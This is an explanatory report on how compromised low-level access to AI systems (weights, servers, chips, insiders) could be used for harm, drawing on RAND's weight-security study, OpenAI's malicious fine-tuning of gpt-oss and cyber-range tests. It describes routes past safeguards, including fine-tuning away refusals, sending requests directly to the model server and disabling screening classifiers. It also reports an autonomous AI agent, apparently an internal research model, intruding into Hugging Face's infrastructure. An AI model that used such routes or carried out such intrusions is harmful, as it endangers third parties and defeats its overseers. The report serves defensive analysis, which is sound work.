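# Compromised low-level access to AI systems: how it could be turned into a weapon, and how it can be secured

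## What low-level access to an AI system means

Low-level access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the ability to read, change, use or stop the system by working beneath its ordinary interface. People usually use a system such as ChatGPT or Claude through a web page, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs send it requests. Beneath these interfaces, the system depends on files, programs, memory, processors and buildings, and anyone who controls one of these can affect the system without typing anything into the chat window.

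The better-known security problem is at the interface, where users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. An attacker with low-level access may not need a jailbreak, because they can already reach the files and machines that produce the answers.

The worry is weaponisation, meaning the use of a compromised AI system to cause serious harm to third parties, for example by cyberattack, biological attack, sabotage or covert influence. Theft alone does not qualify, since a rival firm that copies a model to sell it more cheaply harms the developer and perhaps nobody else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms of malicious use as criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. The evidence for them is uneven. AI companies have reported that malicious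 actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons comes from testing. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Those safeguards are much of what an attacker with low-level access would hope to bypass.

### One request, from the chat window to the building

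Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a clause in a lease. The request reaches the provider's interface, where software checks the user's account and its permissions. Filters may then screen the text. The provider's software then combines the request with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user generally does not see. These instructions might set the chatbot's tone or list subjects it should decline. The combined text goes into the model.

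A trained model consists of an architecture, which is the plan of its layers and connections, and its weights (also called parameters), which are the numbers it learned in training. Llama 3.1, which Meta released openly, has 405 billion parameters (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025, *Guillotine*). To run the model, a computer turns the input text into numbers and passes them through the layers, multiplying by the weights, until it has a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again. The model's tendency to refuse certain requests is stored in the same weights as its grammar and factual knowledge, not in a separate file.

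A computer stores each weight in a number format that uses a fixed number of bits. At 16 bits each, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes. That is more than fits in the memory of a single graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, so the weights are spread across several GPUs.

Mickens and colleagues describe a model service as a distributed system with one or more queues of requests and one or more copies of each model. The GPUs do most of the arithmetic. Ordinary processors (CPUs) share out requests among the GPUs, move data between the server's main memory and the memory on each GPU, manage caches of earlier tokens and half-finished results, and control the model's access to outside databases and devices. An attacker who compromises software on the CPU side can therefore often reach the user's text, the weights and the unfinished answer, unless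 the hardware has special protection against it.

The next layers below that software are the drivers, which are the programs an operating system uses to control a GPU, and the firmware, which is code stored on the device itself. The chip is below those, followed by the server with its power supply and network card, and then the building with its locks, cables and staff. The answer about the lease passes back up through all of these layers.

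### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards are measures that restrict misuse, such as trained refusals, classifiers that screen requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring. Researchers who classify them look mostly at the upper part of the stack. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) arranges defences in a pipeline of input, model and output layers, where a request that fails one check goes no further. *SoK* (2026), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, also sorts them by stage. Some screen the input before it reaches the model, some write guardrails into the system prompt, and some monitor or modify the output as the model generates it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds access restrictions that limit dangerous capabilities to vetted users and purposes.

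The lower layers also have protections, but these guard the machine regardless of what a request is about. A memory chip, for example, stores a poem and a recipe for a toxin in the same way.

| Layer | Protections there | Who need not pass them |
|---|---|---|
| Interface and accounts | Identity checks, vetted access, usage logs | Anyone who can send requests from inside the provider's network |
| Filters around the model | Classifiers on requests and answers | Anyone who can reach the model server directly, or who holds a copy of the model |
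| System prompt | Written rules and refusals | Anyone who can edit the configuration |
| Weights | Trained refusals | Anyone who can alter the weights |
| Number format and GPU memory | Error correction, separation between programs | Anyone who controls the drivers or can disturb the memory physically |
| Drivers, firmware, operating system | Access control, signed updates | Anyone who controls a more privileged component |
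| Chip | Trusted execution environments, which should keep data secret even from the machine's owner | Anyone who can defeat the chip's own protection |
| Server and building | Locks, guards, network limits, staff vetting | Insiders with a valid key |

The right-hand column follows from where each check runs. A filter is a program between the interface and the model, so it can't check a request that enters the system beyond that point. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), for example, proposes a defence that rewrites the user's prompt before the model receives it, and explicitly excludes threats that bypass the prompt layer, such as manipulation of the model's internal representations or fine-tuning (further training on a chosen set of examples). More generally, *Cascade* (2026) points out that guardrails in an application tend to be built on the assumption that the software and hardware beneath them are intact.

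A copy of the weights on somebody else's computer lacks the filters, account checks and logs that are part of the provider's service. Trained refusals are part of the weights themselves, so they remain until the new holder removes them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) makes the same distinction for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download: malicious actors can disable external monitoring and filters, and can fine-tune away the model's trained safety behaviour.

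A provider's refusal stops only users who depend on that provider, as an incident at Hugging Face showed. In July 2026 the company, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had compromised parts of its production infrastructure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recounts that the company's response team wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. Frontier models behind commercial APIs refused the requests because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Because the team also changed models, the episode does not prove that the same model would have refused on one machine and complied on another.

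What an attacker can do depends on more than their position in the stack. Someone who can cut the power to a data centre is below every layer in the table but cannot read the model's weights.

### Reading, changing, using and stopping

An attacker with this access can read, change or stop the system. Security engineers traditionally describe these as breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. For AI systems, unauthorised use is worth adding as a fourth category, because a capable model can be used to attack others. The study of model security by RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, covers only the theft of weights. It treats integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate APIs as separate problems that also need attention.

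SecurityWeek, a trade publication, gives the example of a criminal who steals the weights of a bank's fraud detection model, studies how it detects fraud and learns how to get around it. The original file stays where it was, so the bank may not notice the theft. Read access can also expose the private text that customers send. With a general-purpose model, the larger danger is that someone can run the stolen copy. According to RAND, running it without restrictions or monitoring requires only the weights, the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights might reveal, and computing power, at an estimated cost in 2024 of under half a cent per thousand tokens. The possible harms then depend on what the model can do, and include help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

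Changing a system harms the people who rely on it. SecurityWeek gives an example of sabotage in which altered weights disrupt a factory's manufacturing process. Editing a popular chatbot's system prompt so that it quietly favours one side in an election would be covert influence, and would require no knowledge of the weights. An attacker may also remove a model's refusals before using it for another purpose.

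Unauthorised use leaves the weights in place and unaltered. For example, an intruder who has obtained an engineer's credentials could send requests straight to the model server, bypassing the filters. The harms are much the same as from a stolen copy, but the owner can still find the intruder and cut off their access, which isn't possible with a stolen copy. Someone who jailbreaks a model through a paid account is also misusing it, but they are using the ordinary interface and have no low-level access.

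Stopping the system is the crudest of the four. If a hospital relies on a model to decide which scans a doctor should see first, an attacker who disables the servers delays treatment, and the harm depends largely on whether the staff have another way to do the work. A subtler attack stops the classifier that screens requests, which is often itself a model running on a GPU. Depending on how its engineers built it, the service then either halts or continues without screening requests, which lets the attacker get past the safeguard.

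### What a test of the model can leave out

Developers test refusals by sending a model harmful requests and counting how often it complies. The result describes the model as it ran during the test, in one number format on one set of machines. MoSSAIC, a research project in the AI Safety Camp programme, argues that safety properties can depend on choices below the level that researchers examine, and that those choices can change without anyone repeating the test.

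The project calls this lower level the substrate. *Management of substrate sensitive AI capabilities* (MoSSAIC) provisionally defines it as the programmable environment in which a system runs. The definition borrows from the neuroscientist David Marr, who described a cash register at three levels: the addition it performs, the method it uses (such as counting in tens), and the gears. MoSSAIC counts both the method and the gears as substrate, so a language model's substrate includes its architecture as well as its hardware. For security, it is more useful to define substrate narrowly, as everything that carries out a model's computation but isn't part of its mathematical description, such as number format, memory, drivers, chips and power.

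The project cites a 1996 experiment as an example. Adrian Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a program that varies and selects designs over many generations, to configure a chip to tell two audio tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit were not connected to the path from input to output, yet the circuit failed without them because it relied on electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring elements. An engineer with only the circuit diagram would have thought those parts were useless.

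MoSSAIC also draws on a finding about language models. To learn what a component does, researchers switch it off and see how the output changes. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the rest of the network partly makes up for the loss. Some of this comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the signal by dividing it by a measure of its size. Removing a component usually shrinks the signal, so the divisor shrinks too and whatever remains grows. Suppose the score for the correct next word is 10, of which the component supplies 0.5, and the divisor falls so that the remainder grows by 2%. The new score is 1.02 × 9.5 = 9.69, a drop of only 0.31, so a researcher who took the drop as the component's contribution would underestimate it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm makes up for about 30% of a component's direct effect on average,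 a figure they call directional rather than precise.

This is fairly weak support for a security argument, because LayerNorm is part of the network's mathematics, which makes it substrate only in MoSSAIC's wide sense, and no attacker is involved. The example does show that a part researchers often treat as a technicality can distort their measurements. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), which is closer to the security problem, argues that changes to hardware and basic execution components can alter access control, isolation and the conditions under which safety constraints operate, even where the system's intended behaviour stays the same. A component that passes a security test on its own may lose the tested property once engineers build it into a larger system. An attacker can look for such gaps, for instance through Rowhammer, a fault in memory chips that allows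 repeated access to one row to flip bits in neighbouring rows.

### How to judge a reported attack

A threat model states who the attacker is, what access and resources they have, what they want and what the attack results in. Without one, reports of attacks and defences are easy to misread, because a success rate alone does not show which kind of attacker was tested. *AlcaTRAz* is unusually clear in distinguishing an attacker who does not know that a defence exists, one who knows that it exists but not which rule it applies, and one who knows the rule and can optimise against it. The experiments tested only the first kind, and the paper claims no robustness against the third.

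For low-level access, six questions do most of the work:

1. Who must the attacker be? A bored amateur, a criminal group, an employee and a state intelligence service have very different means. The attacker need not be human: OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion named an internal research model, running in the company's own cyber evaluations, as the principal driver.
2. What access does the attack assume? An attack that begins with administrator rights on the server has skipped what may be the hardest part.
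3. What did the attacker achieve? Crashing a model, copying it and controlling its answers are far apart in difficulty and in consequence.
4. What step remains before anyone outside the company comes to harm? A stolen model still needs computers to run on, and written help with a biological weapon still leaves the laboratory work.
5. What defence exists, and who has to apply it? A setting that a cloud provider can switch on is a different matter from a flaw that only a new chip will cure.
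6. Is the evidence an incident, an experiment or an argument? An incident shows that someone had both the means and a motive. Researchers in a laboratory choose the conditions, and frequently own the machine they attack, so their success establishes that a thing is possible and says little about how likely it is. For the gravest outcomes, such as a biological attack planned with a stolen model, argument may be the only evidence available before the event.

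## Theft of model weights

Copying the finished weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable of its day) costs very little compared with training it. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief needs only the file, not the computing power, data and know-how a competitor would need to reproduce the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the RAND study mentioned earlier (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), gives this as one reason to concentrate on weights. The other is that developers have a realistic chance of restricting access to weights, because few people need to read them in full. A model's architecture is harder to protect because an engineer can memorize it and many colleagues need to know it anyway.

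The study covers only theft, in a broad sense that includes imitating a model from its answers. Nevo and colleagues discussed tampering with a model only where it might help a thief, for example when a company relies on the model to recognise malicious network traffic.

### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, senior staff of frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They also searched academic papers, company reports and the press for real attacks. With the experts' help, they sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the classes below it can.

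| Class | Roughly comparable to | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months, or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
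| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills and state resources, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

OC3 includes both resentful researchers and criminal gangs. They have little in common, but Nevo and colleagues group them because defending against either takes about the same investment, even though the measures overlap only in part. They also estimate that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so an AI developer that interests such a state can't count on being too small a target.

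The scale measures effort in people and months, which made sense in 2024. It is less suited to intrusions carried out by AI agents, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Thirty-eight ways in

The study lists 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Most have documented uses outside AI. When Nevo and colleagues found no public example of a method, they included it if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several said it had been used in secret.

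The experts then helped score each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. A score of 1 means a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means a chance above 80%. The table lists one method from each category.

| Category (number of methods) | One method in it | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
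| Running unauthorised code (4) | A stock of zero-days, flaws that the vendor doesn't yet know about | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Social engineering, such as deceiving staff into giving up a password | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Deliberate backdoors in security products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Extra, less secure copies of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
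| AI-specific attacks (5) | Working out weights from a model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access (7) | Direct access to sensitive machines | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

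These numbers apply to an average technology company with only the security tools that everybody has. Where a method targets a particular defence, the company is assumed to have that defence too. An attack counts as a success if it helps the thief get closer to the weights, even if he never obtains them. A 5 for social engineering therefore doesn't mean that a criminal gang has an 80% chance of stealing a frontier model.

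Low scores can understate the risk because they describe a single attempt. If ten independent groups each have a 20% chance of completing a step, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

**Physical access.** Some of these methods are cheap. RAND found a USB cable on sale for $180 with a hidden chip that gives an outsider remote control of the attached computer. In London, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed keystroke recorders at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank. Encrypting the stored weights doesn't solve the problem, since an intruder can leave a device behind and wait for a legitimate user to decrypt the weights. Other methods are violent. Robbers incapacitated a guard at a data centre in Chicago and took server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. On the day of the 2021 coup, Myanmar's military sent armed soldiers into data centres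 across the country. None of these intruders is known to have wanted an AI model. The cases show that such methods work against guarded buildings, but they aren't evidence that anyone has used them to steal weights.

**Side channels.** A side channel is an unintended leak of information through, for example, a chip's power consumption, radio emissions, sound or timing. Researchers have recovered decryption keys from outside the room with equipment that cost $3,000. A thief who has already copied a model's encrypted weights needs only the key, which is commonly 256 bits long. Many experts think that side channels leak too slowly for a thief to steal all the weights themselves, which would be 8 trillion bits for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. According to RAND, GPUs and other AI chips are more vulnerable than older hardware because they are relatively new.

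**Hardware supply chains.** A developer depends on companies that make its GPUs, servers, security keys and air conditioning, and an attacker can get in through any of them. Thieves stole the financial details of 110 million customers of the retailer Target after getting in through its heating and ventilation contractor. For decades the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and read the messages of the governments that bought them. Firmware flaws at the hardware maker Gigabyte put millions of data-centre servers at risk. There is weaker evidence that states have altered computer hardware. RAND cites reports that China tampered with equipment for top US companies, but only as an allegation.

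### What only states can do

Nevo and colleagues judged that eight methods are probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Their summary says "about a dozen", and the published scores actually give nine, which suggests how rough the exercise is. Going by the scores, the nine are:

- deliberate backdoors in access-control products
- working out weights from a model's answers
- side channels
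- defeating electronic locks and cameras
- breaking into tamper-resistant hardware
- armed break-ins
- military takeover
- training agents to apply for sensitive jobs
- pressure on the organisation through investors or partners

Most of these attacks have little to do with ordinary software security. A company may have no defence against them if it has planned only for criminals, however quickly it installs updates.

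The experts also disagreed most about this part of the range. Their views on ordinary hacking, and on attackers up to OC3, were fairly close. Their opinions varied especially on side channels and access to zero-days at scale. They agreed mainly that nobody knew how feasible the AI-specific methods were, and their estimates of how hard it is to work out a model's weights from its answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

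RAND argues that its scores may be too low, because most state-backed hacking groups go undiscovered for years and, according to many of the national security experts it interviewed, the vast majority of the most ambitious operations never become public. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. The scores for OC4 and OC5 are best read as the informed opinion of a small group, most of whom commented on only a minority of the methods.

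Experts agreed more on what to do. RAND urged developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to them, harden the software through which staff use them, and set up programmes against insider threats. It thought most of its urgent measures were feasible within about a year. But some experts wanted the number of people with access cut to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. In 2024, RAND did not believe anyone could protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states.

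### Size as a defence

Weights have one property that helps the defender, which is that there are a lot of them. Take a model with 1.05 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it over a network is the number of bits divided by the speed of the connection:

- at 1 gigabit per second, 8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours
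- at 1 megabit per second, 8.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>6</sup> = 8.4 million seconds, or about 97 days

A thief on the faster connection could finish overnight. On the slower one he would have to stay undetected for more than three months.

A limit on outgoing bandwidth might be tolerable because a chatbot's normal output is tiny compared with its weights. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, a connection of 1 megabit per second can carry roughly 31,000 tokens a second. RAND lists physical bandwidth limits among the measures that might take around five years to put in place. It recommends enforcing them in hardware, because an intruder who controls the software could remove a software limit. Anthropic said in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, that it had put preliminary limits on outgoing bandwidth around its weights.

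The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others said they don't stop theft and would severely harm legitimate use. A limit could fail in at least four ways.

The thief can shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight, which halves the time, to about 49 days, but reduces the model's quality somewhat.

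A large provider runs many copies of a model, so an intruder who has compromised ten separate clusters could take a different tenth of the weights from each, which would cut the time needed from 97 days to less than ten. A single limit on the whole company's outbound traffic would have to be high. If its servers together produce 10 million tokens a second, they need about 320 megabits per second for text alone. At that speed, the weights could leave in a little over seven hours if the intruder displaced the legitimate traffic.

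A thief may not need the network to steal model weights, because a pocket-sized drive can hold the whole file. A limit on network transfers therefore has to come with control over who can plug in a device and what leaves the building. The limit also has to cover every copy of the weights. RAND warns about backups, files left over from training and copies that a researcher meant to delete.

Finally, the thief can be patient, since ninety-seven days is not long for a group that expects to remain in a network for years. But a slow theft gives the defender more time to notice it, and the model may be out of date by the time the last part arrives. RAND left open whether part of a model's weights would be of any use to a thief.

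On balance, the limit looks worth having, mainly because it gives monitoring a chance to catch a theft that could otherwise be over before anyone looks at the logs. The limit is much less useful without monitoring.

### What has actually leaked

RAND counted one publicly known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a model from the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model.

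In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in at the developer. The leaks provide almost no evidence about whether a spy could get into a company's data centre.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked them for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their models' weights, and for details of their defences. He wrote that a hostile non-state group with an advanced model could endanger all of humanity, and that a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. Alper reported the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of a Reuters story, and noted that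 few cases of malicious actors stealing weights are known. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

This silence is hard to interpret. A state that stole a model would have no reason to announce it, and a company might not notice the theft, or might notice and say nothing. Perhaps nobody has managed it yet, or few have tried because there are easier ways to get much of what they want. Khanna's request is useful because outsiders would learn more about the danger from failed attempts than from the handful of leaks.

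### Copying a model through its answers

The easiest alternative to stealing weights is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more capable "teacher". Companies routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but using it to copy a leading model without permission breaks AI companies' terms of use.

In September 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI issued an advisory on Chinese firms extracting capabilities from American AI models, which Help Net Security summarised in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late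 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. According to the advisory, the firms used intermediaries to hide the origin of the requests and spread them over many accounts. The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the true cost of the data obtained this way.

Training a new model on another model's answers does not involve low-level access, because the requests arrive through the ordinary interface and the weights stay where they are. The new model resembles the original in the areas the questions covered, but it may lack abilities that nobody asked about, and it learned from answers that the original's safeguards had already filtered. A stolen copy of the weights has everything the original has, including whatever the developer chose not to offer the public.

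A bandwidth limit does not prevent someone from copying a model through its answers. A billion tokens of text come to about 4 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the 1.05-terabyte weight file, and they look like normal traffic because they are answers to requests. The agencies instead recommend stricter identity checks, watching for accounts that run nonstop, and sharing warning signs between companies. They also suggest giving suspected copiers varied or less detailed answers, or quietly switching them to a weaker model. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse service without knowing why.

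Politicians often use "theft" to mean both stealing a model's weights and copying the model by training on its answers. Representative Bill Huizenga's proposed Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would expose Chinese and Russian copiers to sanctions, is aimed at "query-and-copy techniques", according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. That may be a serious commercial and strategic problem, but it isn't evidence that anyone has broken into a data centre. If anything, it weakens the motive for doing so, at least for models on sale to the public. It doesn't weaken the motive for stealing models that a developer keeps to itself, because outsiders have no answers to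 learn from.

### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Size does not protect the ideas behind a model from theft. In July 2026 RAND extended its framework to what it calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that, for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. That is a factor of roughly 2.8 (2<sup>12/8</sup>) per year. A rival who steals a year's worth of such improvements could therefore do with one computer what used to take nearly three.

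An insight may be only a few lines of code, and it can leave the company in a short conversation or on a screen that a visitor sees. It also exists in many places, including documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, so the advice to keep everything on a few guarded servers doesn't work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors and propose compartmentalisation as the main defence, so that fewer people know the whole of any secret.

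In 2024 the experts thought that an attacker in the two lowest classes had at most a 20% chance of getting help from an employee through bribery or persuasion. The participants in the newer study rated human intelligence threats, and weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for all five classes, including the two lowest. These ratings don't contradict each other because they concern different assets. It is hard to get an employee to copy a terabyte of guarded data, but even an amateur can listen to a conference talk in which a researcher reveals too much.

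A company that protects its insights still needs to protect its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat weight security as the starting point, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques that produced them. They accept that a company might reasonably guard its weights more strictly than its insights if it thinks the weights are the likelier target. The risk of weaponisation is another reason to do so, because someone who steals the weights has a finished model and doesn't need to find the data and computing power to train one, as someone who steals an insight would.

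## What an attacker could do with an unrestricted model

Anyone who holds a model's weights can weaken its trained refusals. What a thief can then do depends on what the model can do without restrictions. Developers and government institutes measure this by testing closed models with the safeguards switched off. Tests of open-weight models provide further evidence. OpenAI carried out the most thorough study by a developer, on a model it was about to give away.

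### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model to be as capable of harm as they could make it, a method they call malicious fine-tuning and describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers of open models had usually estimated the danger of a release by counting how often the model refused harmful requests, but the researchers argued that a determined attacker would modify the model.

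The study's hypothetical attacker has technical expertise, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but still couldn't build a model of this standard from scratch. That budget is more than the $1 million RAND allows its third class of attacker, so the study's attacker is more like a state-backed group or a rich company than a criminal gang.

The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, while its score on a test of hard science questions stayed about the same. They then trained one version for biology, using a web browser and specialist material, and another for hacking, using 264 "capture-the-flag" puzzles. In these puzzles, the player breaks into a small system to find hidden text.

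For comparison, they used three leading open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its safety framework. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. A score below o3's was therefore a reason to think that gpt-oss, even at its worst, was not High either.

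On OpenAI's four biology tests, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It scored higher than human experts on written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, but fell well short of experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that weakness.

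The hacking version of gpt-oss hardly improved on the original. Its gain on professional-level puzzles was small enough to be due to chance, and it still scored below o3. In five simulated networks, no model reached the goal without hints. The original had never refused a hacking task in these tests, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or stopped too soon, and had little to do with security knowledge. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws on his own computer could make that many attempts, but one inside a live network would probably be caught first.

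OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. The study's design is clearly better than counting refusals, but OpenAI was judging its own product, most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for the real task, and better data or tools might have made the model more capable. These limitations could have led OpenAI to underestimate the risk. However, the team didn't retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added beyond them.

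I'd be inclined to worry more about the standard than about the measurements.

Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models allow. If every developer does the same, small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous level without any single release looking reckless. The researchers acknowledged this and warned that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued.

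### What later open models have changed

Less than nine months after the study, the best open models had probably passed o3, the closed model that OpenAI had used for comparison. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, on which gpt-oss-120b gets 140.8 and o3 gets 147.3. Kimi K2.6, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in April 2026, gets 151.6. The comparison is rough because the margins of error overlap and the score measures general ability, not skill in biology or hacking.

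The evidence on hacking is more direct. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. Safeguards barely hindered the tests.

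Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The safeguards also block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for comparison. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who saw users of Russian-language forums discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking.

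Z.ai was more careful with the next version. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company withheld the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. Such a delay gives defenders a head start, but it ends permanently when the weights are released.

### Cyberattacks

AISI measures hacking ability in "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an attack from beginning to end. One of them, The Last Ones, is a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in May a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model completed it in 6 of 10.

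Open models are some way behind. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, completed the attack but averaged only step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. These averages understate the gap because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

The Last Ones is an easy target in some respects because the model starts with network access, no defender is watching, and setting off alarms carries no penalty. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports results that AISI published in December 2026. With their safeguards disabled, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6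 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The researchers gave the models a goal but no further guidance.

The simulated network still had no human defenders, AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside the network than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

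Attackers can also study a software update to find the flaw it repairs, then exploit that flaw against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for the Firefox browser, and the model built working exploits for 8 of them by itself. Anthropic's public models could also build some with their safeguards off. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that attackers wouldn't need to steal, had turned Firefox fixes into working exploits for six releases before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

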